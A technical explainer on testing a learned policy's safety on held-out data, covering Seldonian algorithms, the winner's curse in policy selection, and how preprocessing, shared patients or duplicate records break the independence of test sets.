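# Testing the Safety of a Learned Policy on Data Held Out from Its Selection

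## Policies, safety properties and the division of data

A held-out safety test is a statistical check on a decision rule that a computer has learned from data. The developer sets aside part of the data, uses the rest to choose one promising rule, and then tests on the reserved part whether that rule keeps a specified kind of harm or unfairness within a set limit. If the evidence is too weak, the developer does not adopt the rule. The test needs separate data because a search through many rules favours those that happen to score well on the data used in the search, so the chosen rule's score on those data usually overstates how well it will perform (statisticians call this the winner's curse). Researchers have applied the method to insulin dosing, the prediction of students' grades, digital marketing and language models.

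### Policies and the search among them

A policy, written θ, is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. An insulin pump's controller turns facts about a person and a coming meal into a dose. A classifier that filters job applications turns a résumé into a decision to read on or to reject. A language model turns a prompt into a response, usually with some randomness, so its policy assigns a probability to each possible response. The set of policies under consideration, Θ, may contain just two treatment rules, or one policy for each possible setting of a neural network's weights.

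A learning algorithm searches Θ for a policy that scores well on some objective f, such as accuracy or average reward. The trouble is that f(θ) describes a population, meaning all the patients, applicants or prompts that the policy could meet, and nobody observes the whole population. The algorithm has only a sample. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, illustrate the difference with a rule that predicts an outcome Y from an observation X. Its true objective is

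f(θ) = −E[(θ(X) − Y)²],

where E stands for the average over the population. The algorithm replaces this with the average over the m cases on record. A second sample of m cases would give a different estimate for the very same policy, while the population value would stay where it was.

### The safety property

The safety property g(θ) measures undesirable behaviour over the whole population. The policy is safe when g(θ) ≤ 0 and unsafe when g(θ) > 0. Like f, g(θ) is a population value that the developer can only estimate.

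One common choice for g(θ) is a harm rate minus an allowed limit. For a treatment that helps most people and harms a few, this is the share of people whom the policy harms minus the largest share that the developer will accept. In an application in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), the limit was 2.5%, and a policy of treating everyone had a harm rate of 3.92%, estimated from the study's test cases. This gives g = 1.42 percentage points, which is above zero, so the policy fails. Treating no one gives g = −2.5 percentage points, which is safe but useless. The safety property does not rank policies by merit, so the developer needs the objective f for that.

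The limit can also be the harm rate of the policy already in use, in which case g measures how much worse the new policy would be. Thomas and colleagues point out that the user then only needs to recognise a bad outcome, such as a day with dangerously low blood sugar, without knowing which pump settings would cause one.

Fairness fits the same form. Take a policy that predicts the aptitude of job applicants from two groups, and compute its mean prediction error (predicted minus actual) within each group. If d(θ) is the difference between the two means and ε is a tolerance, then

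g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε.

Under this definition, a policy can predict higher aptitude on average for one group without raising g, since that group may in fact have higher aptitude. The value of g rises when the policy predicts too high for one group and too low for the other.

Thomas and colleagues work through an artificial case in which they know the population exactly. The two groups are equally common. True aptitude is normally distributed around 1 in the first group and around −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise with the same standard deviation. The most accurate prediction is two thirds of the résumé score. In the first group the average score is 1, so the average prediction is 2/3, which is a third too low; in the second group the average prediction is a third too high. The gap is about 0.67, and with a tolerance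 of 0.1 the policy has g of about 0.57. More data would not help, because this is already the best rule for the population, and minimising squared error conflicts with closing the gap. Two usual explanations do not apply, since the algorithm did not see an applicant's group when it made a prediction and the groups were the same size.

A developer could change the objective to penalize the gap. That makes a safer policy more likely, but the right weight for the penalty depends on facts about the population that the user rarely has. The penalty also acts on the gap in the sample, and a policy with a large gap in the population can have none in a small sample. These are reasons to test g separately.

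A policy that is "safe" in this sense is safe only with respect to g, and Thomas and colleagues explicitly do not address harms that the user never thought of. A developer with several concerns needs either several properties, each with its own accepted risk of error, or a single g that exceeds zero whenever any of those properties fails.

### The four steps

The procedure takes a data set D, a safety property g and an error level δ, such as 0.05.

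1. Divide the data. The developer splits D into selection data D1 and held-out data D2, in proportions fixed beforehand. Some papers call D1 the candidate data and D2 the safety data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, put one fifth of their records in the first part and four fifths in the second.
2. Search on D1. Here the developer may train, tune, compare and discard policies at will, and may use D1 to predict which of them would pass the test. The search ends with one candidate policy.
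3. Freeze the candidate. From this point its weights, thresholds and other settings stay as they are.
4. Test it once on D2. The developer computes an upper confidence bound on g for the candidate: a number that lies at or above the true value in all but a share δ of repeated samples. If the bound is zero or less, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found.

The last step, the safety test on D2, is enough to keep the chance of passing an unsafe candidate at or below δ, provided that the first three steps used no information from D2. A poor search on D1 may waste effort on candidates that keep failing the test, but it does not raise that chance above δ. This is convenient for modern systems because testing a trained neural network requires no proof about how it was trained.

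### Training, validation and test sets

Most machine-learning texts divide data into three sets. The developer fits each model on the training set, then compares the fitted models on the validation set to pick one or settle choices such as the size of a network. The test set is used to measure the final model's performance. Lecture notes from UMass Amherst distinguish model selection from model assessment and advise keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

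The training and validation sets both belong to D1, and both may inform the choice of policy. The test set is D2, and it may inform only the decision whether to accept the frozen candidate. Some authors swap "validation" and "test", and others use "validation" for the second part of a two-way split, so the names don't reliably show how a set was used. Records are selection data if a result on them influenced which policy went forward, whatever their label.

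*Available Guardrails* (2026) gives a clear example of a three-way data split for systems that answer only when they are likely enough to be right and otherwise abstain. The procedure divides its planning data into equal construction and selection halves. It builds eight candidate ways of grouping cases on the first half, compares them on the second, and keeps the one with the largest projected coverage. It then refits the scoring model on all the planning data, which is harmless because both halves had already been used to choose the policy. The certification data are used only after this refit, and the system abstains on any group that never passes certification.

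*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a different practice for public benchmarks, which is to split the data into training and test sets, allow anything on the training set, and rank models on the test set. A company that adopts the top model on a leaderboard has used the leaderboard's test set to select a policy, so it needs other data to test that policy's safety.

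### What the probability refers to

The whole procedure is itself an algorithm, a, that takes a data set and returns a policy, a(D). Its designer wants it to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The returned policy is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over random draws of the data D, since a different draw of patients or applicants would have led to a different candidate and a different test result. As Thomas and colleagues explain, it does not describe a given policy θ. That policy is either safe or unsafe, and nothing about it is random, so the "probability that θ is safe" can only be 0 or 1, and we do not know which.

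If 1,000 hospitals each collect their own data from the same population and run the same procedure with δ = 0.05, on average no more than 50 of them will end up with an unsafe policy. This 5% limit applies to all the runs, including those that return no policy, so more than 5% of the returned policies can be unsafe. If the search were so poor that every hospital's candidate was unsafe, up to about 50 candidates might pass by luck, and the rest of the hospitals would receive No Solution Found. Every new policy in use would then be unsafe, but the inequality would still hold.

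The harm rate and the error level δ are both probabilities and are easy to confuse. The harm rate, 2.5% for example, is how often a policy harms someone, and it is part of g. The error level δ is how often, over repeated data sets, the procedure returns a policy whose harm rate exceeds the limit. A developer could tolerate harm to one patient in forty and still want a δ of one in a thousand, or the reverse.

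δ has to be above zero because any finite sample could be misleading by chance. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, by the same researchers as the 2017 paper, notes that an algorithm that had to be certain would never act.

### No Solution Found

A refusal can have different causes. The candidate may be unsafe. The user may have asked for something impossible, such as several definitions of fairness that no policy can satisfy together. Or the candidate may be safe, but there may be too little held-out data to show it at the chosen δ. The output is the same in each case, so No Solution Found does not show that the rejected policy was harmful.

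The inequality also requires a value of g for a refusal. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, assume that refusing is safe and set g(No Solution Found) = 0, leaving the practitioner to decide what happens next, such as returning to the base model. This convention is generous because an algorithm that always refuses meets the requirement perfectly, so the objective f has to give such an algorithm a low score. A more serious problem is that something still has to dose the insulin or answer the prompt after a refusal. In practice this is usually the existing policy, so refusing is only as safe as that policy. Thomas and colleagues concede that their formulation may not suit applications in which the algorithm must produce some decision and has no fallback.

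*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives evidence that the choice of fallback can matter a great deal. Each pool in the study contained a current program and two proposed edits to it. In 25 pools, no program passed all 24 public checks. Keeping the current program in those pools meant keeping an unsafe program in 14 cases and an otherwise incorrect one in the other 11. Returning to the founder program, from which the line of edits had started, gave a correct program all 25 times. The 14 unsafe cases came from only three lineages, so they are closer to three observations than to 14. Even so, keeping the current program was a bad rule in these pools because that program was already failing.

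### Origins

Holding data out is much older than machine learning. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), Larson introduced it in psychology in 1931 because a prediction rule's error on the cases that produced it was an unreliable guide to its error on new cases. Psychometricians held a symposium on the subject in 1950. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) credits Mosier with the idea of using each half of the data in turn to check a rule fitted on the other, and Stone and Geisser made cross-validation a general method in the 1970s. These statisticians mostly wanted a reliable estimate of error. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues used the held-out set to decide whether to return a policy at all. Their algorithm, which learned policies from past records, returned a new policy only if a single test on reserved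 data supported a minimum level of performance, and otherwise returned No Solution Found. The 2017 preprint extended the test from performance to any g that the user can specify and called the resulting algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. *Science* published the framework as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). *SNPL* (2025) adapted the 2015 procedure to several outcomes at once, as a baseline for a newer method. Also in 2025, Chittepu and colleagues applied the safety test to three small language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, with a g that measures the expected harmfulness of responses.

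## Why a policy looks safer on the data that selected it

The harm rate that a chosen policy showed during the search is too low on average, even when every single measurement was fair.

A policy can look safer than it is even when it was chosen from only two. Suppose that both policies harm 10% of the people they treat, and that a trial of either one is equally likely to show 8% or 12%, so each trial is right on average. The two trials have four equally likely results: 8 and 8, 8 and 12, 12 and 8, or 12 and 12. A developer who keeps the policy with the lower figure sees 8% in three of the four cases and 12% in the last, which averages 9%, although the policy still harms 10%. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) uses an example of this kind, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces.

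### Definition and derivation

Take K candidate policies with true values g₁, …, g_K of the safety property, and write ĝᵢ for the value measured on the selection data. The measurements are unbiased, so E[ĝᵢ] = gᵢ for each policy, where E now averages over repeated data sets. Let s be the policy with the lowest measured value. Selection bias is

E[g_s − ĝ_s],

the average amount by which the chosen policy's true value exceeds its measured one. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, define it the same way, apart from the sign, for any rule that uses data to decide which of several results to report. If the developer names the policy before seeing the data, the bias is zero.

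The proof is short. In every data set, the lowest measurement is no higher than the measurement of any particular policy k, so min ĝᵢ ≤ ĝ_k. Averaging both sides over data sets gives E[min ĝᵢ] ≤ g_k. Since this is true for every k, it is true for the safest policy:

E[min ĝᵢ] ≤ min gᵢ.

The chosen policy cannot be safer than the safest candidate, so its true value g_s is at least min gᵢ. Putting the two together,

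E[ĝ_s] ≤ min gᵢ ≤ E[g_s],

and the selection bias is therefore zero or more. The argument does not require normal distributions or independent measurements. van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves when the first inequality becomes an equality: every policy that is truly best must also come out best, or tied for best, in practically every sample. With noisy data and close competitors that hardly ever happens.

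*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates two gaps between the chosen policy's measured harm rate and its true rate. Suppose the chosen policy showed a harm rate of 6% on the data that selected it, its true rate is 10%, and the safest candidate's true rate is 9%. The measured rate is 3 points below the safest candidate's true rate. The remaining point is regret, the loss from picking the wrong policy. A safety test has to account for all 4 points, because people will be exposed to the chosen policy and not the safest one.

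Researchers in several fields found this bias separately. Capen, Clapp and Campbell described it in 1971 for auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize, an effect known as the "winner's curse". In 1984, Harrison and March wrote about managers' decisions and called the difference between the realised value and the estimate "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler proved in 2006 that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, and named this the "optimizer's curse". *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, mentions an article with much the same analysis, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's. In reinforcement learning, *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) proves the inequality for an estimator that uses the largest of several sample averages as the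 value of the best option.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, state that a method can be unbiased for any one fixed policy and still overestimate how well the policy returned by the search performs. They add that modern methods make this bias much worse because they search among complex policies that tailor each decision to many facts about a person.

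### Twenty equally harmful policies

Suppose a developer compares twenty policies, each with a true harm rate of 10%, and measures each on 200 cases of its own. The standard error of one measurement, which is its typical distance from the truth, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. Most of the twenty figures will fall between 6% and 14%. The lowest of twenty independent, normally distributed measurements lies on average 1.87 standard errors below the true value, which here is 4.0 points. The best-looking policy therefore shows a harm rate of about 6.0%. (An exact calculation with whole numbers of harmed people gives 6.2%.) On 200 fresh cases the same policy averages 10% again.

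The developer seems to have cut harm by two fifths just by choosing among twenty equally harmful policies. If the limit was 7%, all twenty policies exceed it by 3 percentage points. Yet the measured harm of any given policy is 7% or less about 9% of the time, and at least one of the twenty measures that low about 86% of the time. A search for a policy whose measured harm is within the limit will therefore usually find one.

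### What determines the size of the gap

The gap grows slowly with the number of policies compared. The table gives the average gap, calculated with the normal approximation, when all the policies have a true harm rate of 10% and their measurements are independent. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Policies compared | Gap in standard errors | 200 cases each | 2,000 cases each | 20,000 cases each |
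|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

With 1,000 policies and 200 cases the approximation is a little too pessimistic, and the exact gap is 6.1 points.

A common rule of thumb puts the gap at √(2 ln K) standard errors. This is an upper bound that becomes accurate only when K is large. For twenty policies it gives 2.45, while the actual gap is 1.87. Russo and Zou derive it from a more general result, in which the bias is at most σ√(2I), where σ describes the noise in each estimate and I, the mutual information, measures how strongly the choice depends on that noise. I is zero if the developer fixes the choice in advance, and ln K if all K policies are equally good and the developer picks the one with the lowest figure. Picking at random among the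 five policies with the lowest figures, out of twenty, would lower the bound from 2.45 to 1.67 standard errors.

K should count both the policies a developer tried and those that other results would have led the developer to try. Russo and Zou describe an analyst, Bob, who has data on 2,000 genes and three possible measures of weight change. He plots the data, chooses one measure, drops the half of the genes that are rarely active, and reports the strongest correlation among the remaining 1,000. Depending on the data, he could have reported any of 6,000 correlations, and their model counts them all. They expect his early plots to add less bias than his final choice, because the plots depend less on the noise in any single correlation. A developer who tries a few settings and uses the results to decide what to try next is in the same position as Bob.

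The √(2 ln K) bound assumes that extreme errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution. Van Hasselt cites a weaker bound that holds for any distribution. For K estimates with equal standard errors, it equals √(K − 1) standard errors, or 4.4 for twenty policies, which is more than twice the figure for normal errors.

Real differences between the policies shrink the gap, because luck then has less effect on which one wins. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart. When the true values were equal, the gap was 0.85 standard errors. The figures they first published for the other distances were too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. The gap is 0.54 standard errors, rather than 0.22, when the options are one standard error apart, and 0.21, rather than 0.05, when they are two apart. Three policies with harm rates of about 8%,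 10% and 12%, each measured on 200 cases, are roughly one standard error apart. The winner would look about 1.1 percentage points too safe, even though the safest policy would win 73% of the time.

Correlation between the measurements usually shrinks the gap too. Suppose the two policies at the start of this section were tested on the same people, so that both trials came out at 8% or both at 12%. The developer would see 8% half the time and 12% the other half, and the average would be right. Developers often run all candidates on the same cases, and similar policies tend to fail on the same ones. If every pair among the twenty policies had a correlation of 0.5, the gap would fall from 4.0 to 2.8 points, and at 0.9 it would be 1.3. Twenty versions of one network saved a few minutes apart may therefore add little more bias than two or three distinct policies would.

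Selection can inflate scores in public rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between two models' answers, and the site turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few favoured companies could test many variants in private and publish only the best result. In its simulations, with up to 50 variants, a model family with a lower average score could overtake a better one that submitted a single model. Some of that advantage can be real, because variants differ in skill and the company releases a good one. The rest comes from luck in the votes and would disappear in a new round.

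### Do large samples cure it?

For a short list of fixed policies, the size of the gap is largely a matter of sample size. With 20,000 cases for each of the twenty policies, the standard error is 0.21 percentage points, and the winner looks only 0.4 points safer than it is. That error is negligible for a developer who wants to know whether the harm rate is nearer 10% or 20%.

The bound is weaker for flexible policies. A rule with 1,000 yes-or-no settings is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, for which √(2 ln K) is about 37. Even with 20,000 cases, the bound on the gap is 7.9 points. The actual gap should be much smaller, because most of these rules overlap heavily and their measurements are correlated, but the bound is too loose to be reassuring. Russo and Zou allow the number of possible analyses to grow exponentially with the number of cases, and their bound then does not shrink as the sample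 grows.

Van Hasselt cites an experiment by Varma and Simon on an artificial classification problem where the true error rate was 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Varma and Simon tried various settings of a standard classifier, and the best result showed an error rate of 41.7%. Developers often do not think of choosing such settings as a search.

### How often a wrong policy passes

A large sample also helps less with the decision than with the estimate. A confidence bound keeps the chance of accepting an unsafe policy at or below δ only if the developer tests a single policy, fixed in advance. Thomas and colleagues describe the simplest search, in which a procedure tests two policies on all the data at level δ and returns one that passes. The procedure makes an error if it wrongly passes either policy, so its error rate can be as high as 2δ. With δ = 0.05 that is 10%, or 9.75% if the two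 tests are independent.

With twenty policies that are all just over the limit, and independent tests that each pass an unsafe policy 5% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

If 1,000 hospitals each ran this search, about 640 would adopt an unsafe policy, even though each used a test with a nominal error rate of 5%.

More data would not change the 64%. As the sample grows, the confidence bound moves closer to the measured value at the same rate as the winner's advantage shrinks, so the lucky policy passes just as often. With a larger sample, policies well over the limit almost never pass, but the error stays high for policies close to the limit. A search that increases performance until the constraint binds is likely to produce such policies. To bring the error back down to δ, a developer can correct the tests for the number of policies or test only one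 candidate on held-out data.

### Harms too rare to appear

Some harms are so rare that the selection data will probably not contain them. If a policy causes a serious harm once in 500 cases, the chance of seeing none in 200 cases is

(1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰ = 0.67.

The measured rate is still unbiased, because it is zero two thirds of the time and averages about 0.6% the rest of the time, which gives the true 0.2%. But a search for the lowest rate favors policies whose samples happened not to show the harm. Among twenty such policies with independent samples, about thirteen would show no harm, and the search would almost certainly select one of them.

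The search also cannot penalize a harm that is missing from its data. Suppose that a more aggressive insulin dose improves blood sugar slightly on most days but causes a dangerous low once in 500 meals. A record of 200 meals will usually include the benefit but no dangerous low, so a search that rewards good average blood sugar will tend to choose the aggressive dose. A much safer policy, with one dangerous low in 5,000 meals, would have none in 200 meals 96% of the time, so the developer could hardly distinguish the two policies from the data. The developer would need about 1,500 meals for a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-500 harm at least once. The shortage of data limits the test as well as the search, since 200 held-out meals would miss the harm just as often.

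### Other reasons for a drop on new data

The word "overfitted" covers different faults, because it is often applied to any policy that does worse on new data than on old. In the twenty-policy example, the policies existed before the data, so none was fitted to it. Choosing one did not change the policy, and the only error was in its reported harm rate.

Overfitting means that the policy has learned chance patterns in the sample. A dosing rule might learn that patients with a rare combination of traits need a large dose, because three such patients in the records happened to do well on one. The rule will then give bad doses to new patients, who would have done better under a simpler rule. This can happen even to a single policy that the developer never compared with another. Overfitting isn't sharply distinct from the bias that comes from selecting among policies, because fitting is also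 a search, through the possible values of the policy's parameters, and the inequality above applies to the result. Limiting a policy's complexity reduces overfitting but does not remove the bias from picking the best of twenty such policies afterwards.

Contamination happens when test items leak into the training data. A language model that has seen a benchmark's questions and answers can repeat the answers, so its score on those questions overstates how well it can answer new ones. This can happen with only one model and one test. Questions labeled "held-out" can still be contaminated, especially when companies train on text collected from the web.

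Selection, overfitting and contamination all lower a policy's score on fresh data, but a developer can partly tell them apart by retesting every candidate instead of only the winner. If selection was the only cause, the winner's score drops but the average across the twenty policies stays the same. If the policies were overfitted, or had all trained on leaked items, the whole group does worse. To tell overfitting from contamination, the developer has to check the training data for leaked items.

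A faulty measurement can also make every policy look safer than it is, whether or not anyone selects among them. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, call this systematic bias. In one of their examples, all estimates are too optimistic by half a standard error. When the best-looking of ten options is chosen, its estimate is too optimistic by 2.04 standard errors on average, and selection accounts for three quarters of that. They also studied 5,610 decisions on transport projects between 2000 and 2014, each with up to 33 alternatives. Costs overran the estimates by $2.77 billion in total, and they attribute only about 24% of this to systematic bias. That share depends on their statistical model, since nobody can observe what the rejected alternatives would have cost, but it suggests that planners may have been less over-optimistic than the overruns imply.

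Testing on independent cases removes the selection bias, but it doesn't correct for a scorer that misses one harm in three, because the scorer will miss the same share in the new cases. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that some bias can remain after the split, even with accurate records, in evaluations where a model has to predict the outcomes of decisions that nobody took.

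## Why independent held-out data give unbiased evidence

In the example of twenty equally harmful policies, the selected policy had a harm rate of about 6% on the data used to select it, but its harm rate on 200 fresh cases averaged 10%, its true rate. The estimate from fresh cases is correct on average no matter how the developer found the policy. The proof rests on three premises.

### The premises and the proof

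1. The developer fixes the policy before consulting D2.
2. D2 is a sample from the target population and is independent of D1.
3. For any fixed policy, the score of a single case has expectation g.

The score, written h(θ, Z), is what one held-out case Z contributes to the estimate. If g is a harm rate minus a limit of 7%, a person whom the policy harms scores 0.93 and anyone else scores −0.07. For a policy that harms 10% of people, the average score is 0.10 × 0.93 − 0.90 × 0.07 = 0.03, which is exactly g. The held-out estimate is the mean score over n cases,

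ĝ = (1/n) Σ h(θ̂, Zᵢ),

where θ̂ is the policy that the search returned.

The difficulty is that θ̂ is itself random, since other selection data would have led to another policy. The proof gets round this by conditioning on D1, which means taking one possible set of selection data at a time. Given D1, the search has returned one particular policy, and θ̂ is as fixed as if the developer had copied it from a textbook. (If the search uses random numbers, such as random starting weights, the proof conditions on those as well.) By premise 2, knowing D1 does not change the distribution of the held-out cases, so premise 3 applies to each of them:

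E[h(θ̂, Zᵢ) | D1] = g(θ̂).

A mean of n scores that all have this expectation has it too, so E[ĝ | D1] = g(θ̂). Since this is true for every possible D1, it is also true on average over all of them:

E[g(θ̂) − ĝ] = 0.

The left-hand side is the selection bias from the previous section, except that ĝ now comes from D2.

The proof doesn't depend on how the search works, so the search could compare two policies or 2¹⁰⁰⁰, stop as soon as a result looked good, or overfit badly. Overfitting would still produce a worse policy, but the held-out estimate would reflect how much worse it is. With held-out data, the selection bias is zero even for the rule with 1,000 yes-or-no settings and only 200 cases. A held-out test also doesn't require limiting the complexity of the policies that the search may return. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) describes the classical alternative,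 which is to set such a limit and collect enough data to cover all the allowed policies at once.

Premise 3 is easy to meet when the developer can run the policy on each held-out case and see the result. It takes more work when each person received only one of two treatments. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (Li and Imai, 2024) shows how to use a randomised trial to evaluate a fixed treatment rule in this case. Add up the outcomes of the treated people whom the rule would treat, and divide by the number of people treated in the trial. Then add up the outcomes of the untreated people whom the rule would leave untreated, and divide by the number untreated in the trial. The sum of these two figures is an unbiased estimate of the average outcome under the rule. This assumes random sampling, random assignment, and that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. It assumes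 nothing about how the rule was built, so the rule could come from machine learning or be a rule of thumb.

Premise 3 fails if the scores are biased. Bastani and colleagues simulated placing refugees in cities where no placement policy could raise employment above what random placement achieved. Evaluations that relied on a model's predicted outcomes still showed gains of around 60%. Premise 3 also fails for the fairness measure |d(θ)| − ε, which is not an average of single-case scores and needs a different kind of confidence bound.

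### When the two parts of the data are not independent

The proof assumes that, given D1 and the policy, each held-out case is still a fresh draw from the population. Splitting a file in two does not ensure this. Dwork and colleagues write that the usual statistical guarantees apply only if the analyst chose the procedure without examining the data. A developer who looks at the held-out records before choosing which features to use violates premise 1, even if no training program ever opened the file.

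Preprocessing is a less obvious way to break independence. Before training, developers commonly rescale measurements, drop outliers or keep only the most useful features, and they often do so on the whole data set before they split it. The held-out cases then influence the policy. The bias is greatest when the preprocessing uses the outcomes. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, tried to detect Parkinson's disease from 22,277 measurements of gene activity in the blood of 59 people. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.711 when they used only the training data to pick the measurements that best separated patients from healthy people, and 0.998 when they used all 59 people before the split.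 With so many measurements and so few people, some measurements will match the diagnoses by luck, and a search over everyone finds the ones that also match in the held-out people, which is another case of the winner's curse.

It is harder to judge whether steps that ignore the outcomes are safe to do before the split. Datta and Miranda Soberanis also selected measurements by how much they varied, without using the diagnoses, and found no inflation when they did this before the split. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, calls such screening safe. However, Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed by simulation that such steps can cause a large bias in either direction, depending on the data, the preprocessing step, the learning method and the sample sizes.

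Subtracting the average is the simplest example of how this can happen. If the average includes the held-out case, it is pulled slightly towards that case. With 50 records, the variance of the centred held-out cases is 2% below that of the population, while the variance of new cases centred in the same way is 2% above it, so the held-out cases are slightly more typical than the cases the policy will be used on. With 10,000 records the difference is negligible. Preprocessing the whole data set before cross-validation is common. Moscovich and Rosset found 20 articles with cross-validated predictions in a year and a half of *Science*, and seven of them had done this.

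The developer can fix this with almost no extra work by computing the average, the scale or the list of features from D1 and treating them as part of the frozen policy. The policy then handles each held-out case exactly as it will handle a new one.

### The same person on both sides

A developer who never touches D2 can still learn about it from D1 if the two parts share people or near-copies of the same record. Shuffling the rows does not help, because it spreads each person's records across both parts.

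Datta and Miranda Soberanis measured the effect on 5,875 voice recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, about 140 recordings each. When they split the data by recording, the model explained about 10% of the variation in symptom severity (R² = 0.105). When they kept all of each person's recordings on one side of the split, R² fell to −0.037, which is worse than predicting the average for everybody. The model had apparently learned to recognise individual voices from the training data. In a second data set, with 195 recordings from 32 people, the AUROC for detecting the disease fell from 0.892 to 0.780. That drop is harder to attribute to the split alone, because the two procedures also weighted the classes differently.

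Public benchmarks often have test sets that are not independent of their training sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a collection of brain scans whose original release held 3,064 images from 233 patients. Of the 1,600 images in one test set, the study could trace 201 to a patient, and 192 of those 201 came from patients who also had images in the training set. The proportion could be higher or lower among the other 1,399 images, but with about 13 images per patient, a random split of images will nearly always put some of a patient's images in each set. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) checked the 128 data sets of the UCR archive, a standard collection for classifying time series, and found that the test set was not independent of the training set in 41 of them. In 17 of these, the test set contained exact copies of training series. In one, on electricity use, copies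 made up 67 of the 180 test cases. For 65 data sets, the archive lacks the information needed to check whether the training and test sets share a source.

Data on the safety of language models have the same structure, with prompts in place of patients. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) provides the answers of 16 models to the same adversarial questions, for training classifiers that detect harmful answers. If a question that drew a harmful answer from one model is in the training set, a classifier can learn to flag the question and then score well on another model's answer to it without judging the answer. The study therefore keeps all rows that share a question on the same side of the split. *Not Safe for All* (2026) keeps each base prompt together with its five versions in different dialects, then compares wording across the split to find near-copies. This comparison will miss two prompts that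 make the same request in different words, so the grouping is the main protection against overlap.

The right unit to hold out depends on where the policy will be used. If an insulin controller will serve new patients, the developer should hold out whole patients. If it will serve only the person whose records trained it, the developer should hold out later days from that person, because data from other people would measure its safety for them instead.

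### A benchmark with ten guides under eighty names

A developer who knows that the data need grouping can still group them wrongly. CRISPR gene editing uses a short RNA sequence, called a guide, to direct an enzyme to the DNA site it should cut. The enzyme may also cut other sites that resemble the target, and the number of these unintended cuts is the guide's off-target burden. *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design* (Malekpouri and Lotfi, 2026) examines a widely used benchmark for predicting these cuts, which contains 584,949 pairs of a guide and a possible site but only ten guides.

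The file contains eight versions of each guide, so its sequence column holds 80 different strings. Grouping the data by that column spreads the versions of a guide across the training and test sets, though it appears to keep each guide in one set. The model used only the first 20 letters, which are identical in all eight versions, so it was tested on guides it had been trained on. Malekpouri and Lotfi trained the same model under both groupings, keeping the features, settings and everything else the same.

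| Measure | Grouped by sequence string | Grouped by actual guide |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for individual sites | 0.925 | 0.762 |
| Average precision for individual sites | 0.281 | 0.034 |
| Rank correlation with off-target burden | 1.000 | 0.018 |

The last row shows the largest fall but needs the most care, because it rests on only ten data points. It compares the model's ranking of ten guides by burden with their ranking in laboratory measurements. A value of 1.000 means that the model ranked all ten correctly, which Malekpouri and Lotfi take as a sign of memorisation. The 95% interval around 0.018 runs from −0.80 to 0.66, and the figure rose to 0.273 when they changed how many guides each fold held out. They conclude that the model carries no information about the burden of a guide it has not seen, but ten guides are too few to establish this. The evidence that the perfect score was an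 artefact is much stronger. When they removed the features that let the model identify individual guides and sites, its correlation on unseen guides was 0.867. Counting the similar sites in the genome, which requires no training, gave 0.964.

Malekpouri and Lotfi found the same fault in their own earlier work, where they had split a different collection by individual pair. In that split, 99.9% of the validation rows had a guide that also appeared in training. When they split by guide and retrained the same model, the correlation between predicted and measured values fell from 0.811 to 0.464. They point out that standard training scripts split rows at random by default and that this produces no error message.

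### Unbiased does not mean precise

An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the samples the developer could have drawn, but the estimate from any one sample can be far off. If a policy harms 10% of people, a single held-out case gives an unbiased estimate of the harm rate, because the estimate is 100% one time in ten and 0% otherwise, which averages to 10%. Even with 200 cases, measured rates of 8% or 12% are common.

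The proof requires the held-out cases to be independent of D1, but not of one another. Dependence among the cases does affect precision. Suppose the 200 cases are five records from each of 40 people, and any two records of the same person have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the mean is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as it would be for 200 independent records. The standard error rises from 2.1 points to 3.7, the same precision as about 67 independent records would give. The estimate is still unbiased, but a confidence bound that treats the records as 200 separate people will be too tight.

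### What a pass does to the evidence

The proof averages over all runs of the procedure, whether they pass or return No Solution Found, so it does not apply to the passing runs alone.

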